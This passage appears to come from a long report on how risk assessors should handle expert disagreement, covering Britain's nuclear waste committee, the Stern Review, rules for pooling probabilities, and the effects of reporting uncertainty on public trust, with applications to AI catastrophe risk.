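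Another complaint was about how politicians used the advice. CoRWM had stressed that its advice covered only waste that already existed or was unavoidable, and was neither a red nor a green light for new nuclear power stations. Brown (2007), in *Blair accused of nuclear waste 'cover-up'*, reported that Baverstock and Ball accused the prime minister, Tony Blair, of manipulating the committee's decision for political gain. That accusation came from two people who had fallen out with the committee. Still, a simple claim like "experts say we can bury the waste" is easier to repeat than the limits CoRWM put on its advice.

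### What the Stern Review did differently

Three months after CoRWM reported, the British government published another review of a danger to future generations. The economist Nicholas Stern led it at the Treasury with a team of civil servants. The review concluded that the world should cut carbon emissions promptly and sharply, because the damage avoided would outweigh the cost.

Dietz and Morton had each worked on one of the two reviews they compare, Dietz for Stern and Morton on CoRWM's MCDA. Stern used models to estimate the probability of various temperature rises, and ran simulations with many different inputs to estimate the damage. He consulted academics and officials in many countries but had little contact with ordinary citizens. CoRWM consulted citizens at every stage but mostly described its uncertainties in words.

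Dietz and Morton find that the science doesn't explain the difference, because both reviews dealt with harms that are uncertain, irreversible and very long-lasting. Politics explains it better. CoRWM had to win over a British public that distrusted the nuclear industry. The British public already wanted action on climate change, but Stern had to persuade foreign governments that it made economic sense. The methods also reflected what the people in charge already knew how to do. Dietz and Morton find this "disconcerting", because it raises the question of whether the methods determined the conclusions.

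They judge both reviews fit for purpose, but think each lacked something the other had. CoRWM could have used probabilities. The majority's main argument against storage was that it relies on competent institutions for hundreds of years. A 1% chance per decade of losing control of the stores comes to 26% over 300 years, while a 0.1% chance per decade comes to only 3%. Nobody knows the true figure, but each member could have given an estimate, and readers could then have seen how stable they would have to think Britain is for storage to look reasonable.

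CoRWM also weakened its case for more research by asking for an "intensified" programme without making clear how large the uncertainties were or how much research they justified. The government replied equivocally and committed no new money.

Stern's weakness was his choice of discount rate, a value judgement that ExternE's analysts had also faced. The rate sets how much less a harm counts for each year it is delayed. At 1%, £100 of harm a century from now counts as £37 today. At 3%, it counts as £5. Stern chose an unusually low rate, and critics complained that he had not shown clearly enough how much his conclusion depended on it. Dietz and Morton think he could have defended himself better if he had asked members of the public what they thought they owed later generations.

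CoRWM could have used the probabilities without the discount rate. Even at 1% a year, £100 million of harm a thousand years from now counts as less than £5,000 today, so discounting would have removed most of the danger of a repository from the calculation.

### Twenty years later

CoRWM urged the government to act before it lost momentum. Ministers in London accepted geological disposal and the idea that communities should volunteer to host a site. The Scottish government, whose predecessor had co-sponsored the committee, rejected deep disposal and chose near-surface facilities close to where the waste already was. In England, the first search for a site ended in 2013, when Cumbria County Council withdrew, although two borough councils in the area wanted to continue. The government began a new search in 2018.

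The UK still has no site for its nuclear waste repository. Cooper (2026), in *What next for UK's nuclear waste disposal plans?*, reports that west Cumbria is the only area still being considered, after Lincolnshire County Council withdrew. The body in charge sent ministers a recommendation in May 2026 about where to investigate next, but by late November ministers had not published it or made a decision. The repository might open in the 2050s and cost £20–53 billion. The government's project reviewers rate the scheme "red", meaning it has significant problems to solve.

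According to nuclear-news' *Special investigation* (2026), two areas near Sellafield remain in the search, and opposition ended it in three others. Officials, however, said they dropped one of the three, Allerdale, because its geology was unsuitable. *Cumbrian environmental groups quit GDF nuclear waste talks* (Cavanagh, 2026) reports that environmental groups left the local partnership in one of the remaining areas in July.

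The American experience suggests that the consultation was worthwhile. In 1987 Congress simply named Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate site for the country's used fuel, and it later overrode the state's objections. *Why Trump is now looking beyond Yucca Mountain for storing nuclear waste* (Patteson, 2026) describes the site as unfinished and abandoned. *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites In The United States* (Larson, 2026) reports that court judgments against the government have cost $12.2 billion so far. The US government is now trying volunteers too, and five states have signed non-binding agreements to take waste in return for help with new nuclear projects, according to *Nuclear Waste Could Be Headed to Five States in New US Plan* (Natter, 2026).

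So a firm decision from above has not been faster. Finland has done better than either country, and licensed the first permanent repository for used fuel in October 2026, according to Joule Post's *95,000 Tons of Spent Nuclear Fuel Sit in Pools and Casks* (2026). But its host municipality had a veto and already had a nuclear power station nearby, so Finland's success doesn't show that a government should ignore local opinion. The three countries differ in geology, politics and the amount of waste, so comparing them can't show which style of advice works best.

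The delay is weak evidence about whether CoRWM was right to prefer disposal. Owens (2026), in *The push to clear nuclear power's waste-disposal hurdle*, writes that engineers have solved most of the technical problems and that the hard part is finding a place that will accept the waste. The nuclear regulator attributes some of the British delay to government spending decisions. CoRWM also warned in its draft advice that the waste might not go underground for one or two generations, which is consistent with a date in the 2050s.

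The delay does count against the committee's belief that its proposals were "politically feasible and publicly acceptable". People can support a repository in principle and oppose one near their own homes, and CoRWM asked only about the principle. *Public and Stakeholders Engagement in the Decision-processes* (Espejo, 2006) records that in 2005, members of a European project on waste policy said the committee's work seemed to have little contact with real politics, and that this might cause trouble later.

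The condition about storage looks much sounder in hindsight. Cavanagh (2026), in *Uncertainty over West Cumbria nuclear waste plan continues*, reports that moving the existing waste into a repository could take until 2150. When CoRWM reported, the stores had design lives of 50 to 100 years, and regulators expected the waste packages to last about 150 years. Some stores may therefore wear out before the waste in them can be buried, the situation the sceptical members had wanted the government to prepare for.

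## Can expert disagreement be averaged into one probability?

If every member of CoRWM had estimated the chance that Britain would lose control of a waste store, the committee would have needed a way to use their different numbers. One way is pooling, which means combining several people's probabilities into one. Pooling often makes forecasts more accurate, but when experts disagree as much as they do about AI, the pooled probability depends heavily on the rule used to combine their estimates.

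### The case for pooling

An average forecast is often more accurate than the individual forecasts behind it, because some people guess too high and others too low. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament on existential risks now have answers, and the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's. That improvement is large compared with the 0.18 standard deviations that separated the most accurate group of participants from the least accurate.

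But pooling can't remove an error that most forecasters share. On four questions about AI progress, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts gave 24.6%. Averaging the two groups would have given only about 17%. The institute also found no evidence that the median forecast beat a simple extension of past trends.

The other argument for pooling is that a decision-maker has to weigh the experts' views somehow. Suppose a company thinks a catastrophe would be 20 times as bad as releasing a model would be good. It should then release the model only if the chance of catastrophe is below 5%. If one adviser estimates 1% and another 10%, a company that goes ahead is acting as if the combined chance were below 5%, whether or not anyone has calculated it. Writing down the rule for combining the estimates at least lets other people check it.

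### Two averages that differ sixfold

The 2023 adversarial collaboration is a good test of whether expert disagreement can be averaged. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports final medians of 20% and 0.12% for the two groups.

The linear average adds the probabilities and divides by two, which gives 10.06%. The geometric mean of odds first converts each probability to odds, so 20% becomes 1 to 4, or 0.25, and 0.12% becomes about 1 to 832, or 0.0012. Multiplying the two and taking the square root gives odds of about 0.0173, which is a probability of 1.7%. A company with a 5% limit would stop if it used the linear average and go ahead if it used the geometric mean.

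The table shows how the results of the two rules shift when one group changes its mind. The second row uses the groups' medians at the start of the project, and the last two rows use invented numbers.

| Concerned group | Sceptical group | Linear average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 25% | 0.10% | 12.6% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 0.012% | 10.0% | 0.5% |
| 40% | 0.12% | 20.1% | 2.8% |

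If the sceptics divide their estimate by ten, the linear average barely changes, while the geometric mean falls by more than two-thirds. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes this sensitivity as taking experts seriously when they give low probabilities. Whether the sensitivity is desirable depends on why the experts' probabilities are low.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each rule gives exactly the right answer. The linear average is right when one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which, such as when one of two experts has the right model of the world. The geometric mean is right in some other cases, such as when two experts have independent evidence and each overstates its strength by a certain amount.

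The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues against taking the geometric mean of experts' odds, which is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds ("log odds"), because the resulting probabilities may not add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three things will happen, and each of three experts gives a different one a 50% chance and the others 25% each. Since the experts' views are symmetrical, each outcome should get a third. The linear average gives that, but the geometric mean gives each outcome about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. An analyst can scale the numbers up to 100%, but then the pooled chance of one outcome depends on whether anyone asked about the other two.

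The linear average can also give implausible results. One reader of the essay pointed out that if nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth person puts it at 1 in 10, the average is about 1 in 100, which makes buying tickets look like an excellent investment. Other readers replied that averaging log odds has been more accurate than averaging probabilities on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

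That evidence deserves some weight on ordinary questions, but it can't settle which rule to use for catastrophes. The rules barely differ for moderate probabilities (given forecasts of 30% and 80%, one yields 55% and the other 57%). Learning whether 10% or 1.7% was the better forecast of a catastrophe would take something like a hundred similar cases, of which about ten would end badly if 10% were right and about two if 1.7% were right.

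The linear average seems the better default for the 2023 groups. They had argued for eight weeks, so the sceptics' low number probably didn't come from information the others lacked. The groups seem instead to have had different models of the world, with no agreed way to tell which was right. But the equal weights came from recruiting 11 people for each group, not from any finding that the groups were equally likely to be right.

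### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke's "classical model", which dates from around 1990, gives more weight to experts who have done well on other questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) explains how it works. Analysts ask the experts "seed questions", whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn, and each expert answers with ranges. An expert is well calibrated if the truth falls inside her 25% ranges a quarter of the time, and informative if her ranges are narrow. Experts who do well on both get more weight, and those below a cut-off get none.

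In a set of 45 studies, Cooke's weights beat equal weights 44 times. But the test favored Cooke's weights because, as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out, he and a colleague judged the results by the method's own scoring formula, on the same seed questions that had set the weights.

A fairer test uses new questions. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulated eight experts who answered 20 seed questions and then 40 new ones. Weighting the experts by their performance on the seed questions beat weighting them equally by 13–19%. When the analysts also tuned the weights to do as well as possible on the seed questions, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts, and most or all of the advantage disappeared. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert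 Judgement* (2026), which used language models as the experts, found that equal weights did well when all the experts were good, but that Cooke's method had a clearer advantage when some were unreliable.

Weighting experts by their track record helps when some are clearly worse than others and the questions used to score them resemble the real one. Neither condition holds for AI catastrophe by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so weighting by short-term accuracy would favour neither camp. Even lopsided weights would matter less than the choice of averaging rule. Giving one group three times the weight of the other moves the linear average to about 5% or 15%, depending on which group gets more weight.

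The method is more promising for assessing a particular release. A company could ask its assessors what share of attacks will get past a new filter in its first month, and whether outside testers will find a serious flaw. Those questions resolve quickly and are close to what the company needs to know. But the company would need a lot of them. According to one critique of Cooke's method, detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes an estimated 1,500 judgements or more, while a typical exercise has about ten seed questions.

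### Two safeguards that may both fail

Pooling can also erase a point on which all the experts agree. Suppose a model has two safeguards, and a catastrophe requires both to fail. Two experts agree that the safeguards fail independently, so one failing does not make the other more likely to fail. The pessimist gives each safeguard a 0.9 chance of failing, and the optimist gives each a 0.1 chance.

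Suppose two experts agree that two safeguards fail independently, but the pessimist gives each a 0.9 chance of failing and the optimist gives each 0.1. The pessimist then puts the chance that both fail at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the optimist puts it at 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, for an average of 0.41. If an analyst first averages the experts' figures for each safeguard, she gets 0.5, and independence then implies a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance that both fail. The linear average therefore makes the failures dependent, even though both experts consider them independent.

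This correctly reflects doubt about which expert is right. Although the safeguards don't affect each other, the failure of one is evidence that the other will fail too. If the first safeguard fails, the chance that the pessimist is right rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The chance that the second safeguard fails then rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The chance that both fail is therefore 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41, as before.

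Each expert should work through the whole argument with her own numbers, and the company should pool only the final answers. With four safeguards and the same two experts, averaging their final answers gives 33%, while pooling the estimates for each safeguard and then multiplying them gives about 6%. Using the geometric mean doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on which probabilities the analyst pools. With two safeguards, and after rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one, it gives 17% if she pools the experts' answers to "will both safeguards fail?", but 25% if she pools their probabilities for all four combinations of success and failure.

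Even if 41% is the correct average of two experts' estimates of 81% and 1%, neither expert believes it, and it doesn't show why they disagree. If a report gave both estimates and traced the whole gap to how often a single safeguard fails, the company would know to run a realistic trial of one safeguard before deciding.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Pooling expert judgments is harder when the experts disagree about goals as well as facts, as they often do when a company asks for recommendations instead of probabilities.

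Suppose two directors of an AI company, Carla and David, are voting on whether to publish a model's weights. Carla is 90% sure that publishing will spread control of AI among many companies, which she wants. David is 90% sure that it will ruin the company's rivals and leave the company dominant, which he wants. Each director values the outcome they want at +1, the opposite outcome at −2, and not publishing at 0. Publishing is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 to each director, so both vote for it.

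If the company averages their beliefs, it gives each outcome a 50% chance. Publishing is then worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 to Carla, and the same to David. So under the averaged probability, both directors should oppose the plan, even though they both support it.

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) calls this kind of agreement spurious. Economists usually accept the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too. Mongin objects that the principle treats agreement for conflicting reasons the same as agreement for shared reasons. In the example, the directors' disagreements about facts and values cancel out, and at least one director is probably wrong about the facts.

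Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, suggest that a unanimous preference should count only if some single set of beliefs would lead everyone to it, because beliefs can be mistaken and tastes can't. Carla favours publishing only if the chance that control spreads is above two-thirds, and David only if it is below one-third. No single probability satisfies both, so their agreement to publish fails this test.

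A catastrophe would also harm people who never agreed to the bet, so it isn't enough to reply that adults may bet against each other if they like.

Agreement for different reasons is not always spurious in this sense. For example, METR and Anthropic gave partly different reasons for calling the misalignment risk low, but a single set of beliefs could support both positions. It is therefore better to ask assessors for probabilities and values separately, and not to treat a unanimous recommendation as proof that they agree about the danger.

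### Does Arrow's theorem rule out pooling?

Stirling's case against single answers rests partly on Arrow's theorem, which is about merging people's rankings of options. Rankings are hard to merge largely because they don't show how much better one option is than another.

Arrow's theorem does not show that pooling probabilities is impossible, because probabilities are numbers on a common scale and a pooling rule can meet conditions that closely resemble Arrow's. For example, an analyst might require that the pooled probability of an event depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event, and that it match the experts' probability when they all agree. As Tammet and colleagues note, mathematicians showed in the early 1980s that, under certain conditions, weighted averages are the rules that satisfy such requirements.

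A linear average of experts' probabilities can depend on whether it is taken before or after they update on new evidence. Suppose the concerned and sceptical groups both think a new test result is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. If each group updates and an analyst then averages their probabilities, the result is 16.8%. If she averages first and then updates, it is 18.3%. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.4% in either order. The linear average also gives the same answer in either order if, when the groups update, the analyst gives slightly more weight to the concerned group, which thought the result more likely, but she then has to keep track of each group's probability.

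Stirling invoked the theorem for ambiguity, not for disagreement about probabilities, and it does apply to a panel that only ranks options. The results on spurious unanimity would support him better because they hold even when people state how strongly they prefer each option. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) summarises earlier proofs that the usual methods of adding up people's preferences can respect every unanimous preference only if everyone starts with the same probabilities, which experts on AI risk clearly do not.

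### Reporting a range instead

An assessor can also keep the whole set of probabilities, or report its lowest and highest values, instead of pooling them. This approach is known as imprecise probability. The range is 0.12% to 20% for the two groups and 1% to 81% for the two safeguards. In the safeguards case, she can also keep the experts' agreement on independence, because she never mixes their models.

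The drawback is that the most extreme views set the range. If Yampolskiy and LeCun joined the panel, the range would run from about zero to 99%, whatever everyone else thought. A range also doesn't show where most experts fall within it, so it describes their disagreement only crudely unless the assessor also publishes the individual answers. If the company's limit falls within the range, the company needs another rule for deciding what to do.

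### The half-seen die

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes a different kind of range, arguing that a single probability mixes up randomness with ignorance. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Lohn works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. How likely is a star on the next roll? Lohn gives three answers:

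- **Belief**, the strength of the evidence for a star, is 1/6, because you know of one side that has a star.
- **Plausibility**, what remains after removing the evidence against a star, is 4/6, because only two sides are known to be blank.
- **Probability** is 1/3, if you assume that the unseen sides are like the ones you have seen.

Ignorance is the gap between Belief and Plausibility. Lohn writes an assessment as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die, these are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

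Applied to AI, the method shows that the same probability can represent quite different states of mind. The concerned group began at 25%. Lohn's formula divides the first number by the sum of the first two, so [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give 25%. An expert with the first assessment thinks that she knows nearly everything relevant and that a catastrophe is unlikely, while an expert with the second has hardly any evidence either way. A policymaker might reasonably fund much more research after hearing from the second expert.

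Lohn also shows that the two groups could in principle have had the same Belief in catastrophe. If the sceptics' assessment was [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's was [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], their probabilities would be 0.1% and 25%, as they were at the start of the project. The groups would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they don't know. Neither group was asked for its Belief, but Lohn thinks their actual arguments point to different Beliefs.

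His formula is only one way to turn the three numbers into a probability. A common alternative, which Tammet and colleagues describe, splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes. For the die, that gives 5/12 instead of 1/3. For the two groups, it gives about 25% and 50%, so a 250-fold disagreement becomes a twofold one even though neither group's evidence has changed.

### Combining the three numbers

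Lohn's method also requires choosing a pooling rule. The table gives his results for two imaginary experts who put the chance of catastrophe at 15% and 20%. Dempster's and Yager's rules are for experts with independent evidence. Logarithmic pooling, which is related to the geometric mean of odds, is for experts who interpret the same evidence differently.

| What the analyst assumes about the rest | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
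|---|---|---|---|
| It is all ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| It is all evidence against catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| It is all evidence against catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| It is evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| It is evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| It is evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

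The second and third rows show how Dempster's and Yager's rules differ. The experts' agreement on catastrophe has a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and their agreement on no catastrophe has a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the other weights by their total, 0.71, which raises the weight on catastrophe from 3% to 4.2%.

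Experts at 15% and 20% combine to make 4.2%, which is lower than either estimate. Lohn explains that both provide independent evidence against catastrophe, but that holds only if they started from 50%. If they both started from 1% and moved up to 15% and 20% after seeing separate evidence, each has found evidence *for* catastrophe. Tammet and colleagues' correction for starting points then gives a combined probability of 81%. An analyst who doesn't know where the experts started can't tell which figure to use.

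Dempster's rule is least reliable when experts disagree most, which is when an AI company would need it. Suppose one investigator is 99% sure that thieves leaked a model, another is 99% sure that an employee leaked it on purpose, and each sees a 1% chance that it was an accident. The rule discards the two explanations they disagree on and puts the probability of an accident at 100%. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh criticised the rule for results like this.

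Lohn acknowledges that the techniques can give "strange and varied outcomes", which he calls an important shortcoming. He also concedes that Belief and Plausibility are attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that analysts have had less practice with them than with probabilities. His main aim is to communicate risk better rather than to measure it more accurately.

Lohn expects high Plausibilities to encourage stronger policies on AI, but they also need careful interpretation, because an event has a Plausibility of 100% when nobody has any evidence about it. Before anyone had studied polywater, the end of all natural water on Earth would have had a Plausibility of 100%.

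The brief's simplest and most useful recommendation is that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. A company could ask each of its assessors both questions and publish the answers side by side without combining them.

### Harms that nobody has listed

A pooled probability covers only the outcomes the experts had in mind. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that the main obstacle to estimating catastrophic AI risk is that analysts can't list the possible catastrophes, so they can't assign probabilities to many of them.

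One proposal for AI is modelled on terrorism insurance. A US government programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened, such as a radioactive car bomb at a specific street corner in Atlanta, with the wind from a specific direction. For AI, one team would write similarly detailed catastrophe scenarios. A separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate each scenario's probability and cost, and an agency would publish the results before the next round.

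Suppose the underwriters give a new scenario a 1 in 2,000 chance per year and a cost of $40 billion. The scenario then adds $20 million a year to the expected loss, while an analyst who relied only on past events would have left it out. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the process to restrain excessive fear, because an implausible story may look weaker once someone has to spell out every step. Their mathematical model suggests that the writers and underwriters should work independently.

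This proposal is backed by a model but has no track record. Specifying a story's place, date and weapon makes it less likely to come true exactly as written, but the vivid detail can make people think it more likely. To estimate the total risk, an agency needs the probability of the whole family of similar attacks, without counting the same attack under two stories. If the underwriters disagree with one another, the agency still has to choose a pooling rule. Each round should reduce the number of unimagined catastrophes, but nobody can tell how many remain.

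## Does reporting disagreement cause confusion, false balance or delay?

When assessors publish their separate estimates instead of pooling them, readers may trust the assessors less, or may give a fringe opinion the same weight as a well-supported one. A company may also cite the disagreement as a reason to delay action. Psychologists have tested the effect on trust fairly thoroughly, but the evidence about delay comes mostly from the history of tobacco and fossil fuels.

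### Uncertainty about a number

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people. Participants read a short text containing a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the figure (1,484,000). Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), or a sentence saying that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. All participants then rated how much they trusted the number and the people who produced it. The table shows the average change in trust across the four experiments, in standard deviations.

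| How the text expressed uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A sentence in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, a change of −0.15 moves the average reader to about the 44th percentile of readers who were shown no uncertainty, and a change of −0.55 moves her to about the 29th. The −0.03 change is indistinguishable from zero. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that some loss of trust in the number is reasonable, because a reader who thought it was exact has learned that it isn't.

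They repeated the test on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers of a real article about unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the rate of 3.9% made readers see the figure as less certain, but had no detectable effect on their trust in it or in the statisticians. That range is much narrower than the 400-fold range in Anthropic's figures for a new biological weapon. Varying the width of the range had little effect on trust in one of the online experiments, but the widest range was only four times as wide as the narrowest.

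Later studies mostly had similar results. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) gave 10,519 people COVID-19 statistics with or without a range. The range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it did not affect trust in the source. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Most of those studies used made-up situations with no real communicator, so they are weak evidence about how readers would respond to a company they already distrust.

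### Disagreement among experts

A map of disagreement shows readers that competent people reject one another's conclusions, which is more unsettling than a range. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covered 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. It found that most of the harmful effects came from messages about disagreement, which never had a positive effect, while numerical ranges and probabilities never had a negative one.

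The contrast is less clear than that. Their own table includes an early study in which ranges made a source seem more honest but less expert, and another in which disagreement improved readers' view of the state of knowledge. The table lists 17 publications in which disagreement had a negative effect, but in seven of them the only negative effect was lower certainty, either the reader's own or the certainty the reader attributed to scientists. If experts really do disagree, a reader who becomes less certain has understood correctly. Only four of the 17 recorded a loss of credibility.

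In *The Effects of Uncertainty Frames in Three Science Communication Topics*, Gustafson and Rice (2019) showed 2,247 Americans a mock news article about a threat to farm workers. One version added that some experts disagreed. When the threat was climate change, this lowered belief in the claim by about 0.2 standard deviations and its source's credibility by about 0.25, compared with an article that expressed no doubt. It had no clear effect when the subject was the labelling of GM food.

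Two newer studies find even less difference between the kinds of uncertainty. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, pooled 43 articles. Reporting disagreement made attitudes to the message slightly less favourable (−0.12). Reporting imprecise measurement, usually as a range, had a similar effect (−0.15, from only three studies). Neither significantly affected credibility. In *Navigating doubt* (2026), 946 Dutch participants imagined having a severe headache and read about a new medicine. They thought the medicine less effective if its benefit was uncertain, but the stated reason made no difference, whether it was thin evidence, disagreement among experts, or that the medicine worked only under certain conditions.

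Reporting disagreement makes people less sure of a claim, as it should, and does little measurable damage to their trust in whoever reports it. How assessors present the disagreement may matter, since Gustafson and Rice cite evidence that people prefer ambiguity to conflict. Eight assessors might therefore do better to sign one document that states where they differ than to issue eight competing statements.

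Averages can also hide opposite reactions. Gustafson and Rice's review describes an experiment that varied the share of experts who agreed on an environmental policy. Greater agreement increased support for the policy among people who trusted scientists, but reduced it among people who didn't, perhaps because they suspected collusion. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, likewise found that the way communicating uncertainty affects trust depends on whether the evidence fits what people already believe. Van der Bles and colleagues had not found this when they tested attitudes to immigration.

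The stronger argument for admitting doubt is that it can limit the loss of trust when experts turn out to be wrong. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which people heard a government representative talk about how well a vaccine worked, then learned that it worked less well. Trust fell, but it fell less among people whose first message had been uncertain. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues found a similar effect in an experiment with 800 people about vaccine side effects. An AI company that expects to revise its risk ratings as models improve would benefit from this protection, although a catastrophe after a rating of "low" would be a much bigger shock than a weaker vaccine.

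There seems to be no published experiment on telling people that experts disagree about AI risk. The closest study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), surveyed 89 people who attended a discussion at Harvard. Afterwards they were more confident in their views, including those whose estimates of the risk had not changed. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them, while any self-described experts who changed their estimates lowered them. This is mild evidence that hearing the arguments doesn't leave people confused. But the audience chose to come, there was no comparison group, and the survey didn't isolate the effect of disagreement.

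### Doubt as a product

In January 1954, soon after several studies had linked smoking with lung cancer, American tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They told readers there was "no agreement among the authorities" about the cause of the disease, and promised money for research. An executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson summed up the strategy as "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo.

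Cigarettes were already on sale, and governments would act only once they were satisfied that smoking caused harm, so the tobacco companies gained from every year the question seemed open, even if they never won the argument. Fossil fuel interests later used the same method. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan that defined victory partly as getting average citizens to recognise "uncertainties in climate science". Exxon's own scientists had been projecting global warming fairly accurately since the late 1970s. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, showed that a few scientists had helped to cast doubt on both climate change and the harm from tobacco.

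Journalists unintentionally created false balance in their coverage of global warming. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied how four leading American newspapers covered the subject between 1988 and 2002. Just over half of the articles in their sample gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to the warming and the view that natural variation explained it, although most climate scientists by then held the first view.

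Nobody can say how many years of delay this caused, because the companies also lobbied, and millions of people liked smoking and driving. But the tobacco case is good evidence for verdicts. Ten scientists advising the US Surgeon General, chosen from a list the industry had been allowed to object to, reviewed some 7,000 articles and concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The next year, Congress required warnings on cigarette packets. A report with a separate section for the companies' doubts would have served the public worse.

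The "Frank Statement" would also have been a poor map, because it reported disagreement without conditions. The companies did not name the evidence that would satisfy them, or accept that governments should act if the link proved real. Plural and conditional advice would have had to do both.

Scepticism about AI catastrophe only partly resembles these campaigns. Climate sceptics disputed a conclusion that most specialists had reached from measurements. Specialists have reached no such conclusion about AI catastrophe, and the disagreement in the surveys and the 2023 collaboration looks sincere. The resemblance is closer when a company says the matter is unsettled after its own tests have measured a danger.

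### Which views belong on a map?

Reporting how many experts hold each view may not be enough to prevent false balance. In an experiment by Derek Koehler (2016), which Gustafson and Rice's review includes, people saw how many economists took each side of various issues. Those who also read a comment from each side were worse at telling the issues on which economists nearly all agreed from those on which they were split. Similarly, if a risk assessment gives one paragraph to a view that seven assessors hold and another to the eighth assessor's objection, some readers may think the assessors were more evenly divided than they were, even if it states the count.

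The map therefore also needs a test for which views to include. It would be reasonable to include a view if its holder states her reasons and evidence, and answers the other assessors' criticisms in writing. Most members of Britain's nuclear waste committee applied a similar test when they discounted a campaign group's unexplained radiation figures. The people who gave early warnings about ozone would have passed because they could describe the chemistry.

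Requiring dissenters to name a result that would change their minds would have made things difficult for the tobacco companies, but it would also exclude much of the real disagreement about AI. The concerned and sceptical groups of 2023 spent eight weeks looking for such results and found almost none that would matter before 2030. It would be better to keep those views and label them as ones that near-term evidence is unlikely to settle.

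A well-funded doubter can hire people to supply reasons and answer critics, so the map should also show who pays each assessor. This may help less than hoped, because in three small Australian experiments, readers consistently discounted a dissenter who lacked relevant expertise, but a dissenter's vested interest affected belief only among the students.

If the person who applies the test works for the developer, she can use it to exclude inconvenient critics. Publishing the rejected views, with a sentence on why each one failed, would make this harder to hide.

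### The sea-level range that left out the ice

Demanding agreement before reporting a danger can lead readers to underestimate it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science for governments, made this mistake in its 2007 report, which projected that the sea would rise by 0.18–0.59 metres by the 2090s across all its emissions scenarios. The top of the range in its 2001 report had been 0.88 metres, so a reader comparing the two might have thought the danger had shrunk.

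The 2007 range left out rapid changes in ice-sheet flow. Satellites had shown glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica speeding up, but the models of the time couldn't reproduce this, and the published research offered no agreed way to estimate how far it would go. The authors therefore gave a range for what they could model and described the rest in words. They wrote that the upper figures would rise by 0.1–0.2 metres if ice flow increased in line with temperature, and that they could not rule out larger increases.

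The IPCC disclosed the warning, but in the text around the table that listed 0.59 metres. An engineer who copied the number into a plan for a sea wall would have left the warning out. Later that year, the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in *Science* that the emphasis on consensus had put too much weight on the numbers everyone could accept, and that governments now needed a fuller account of the uncertainty.

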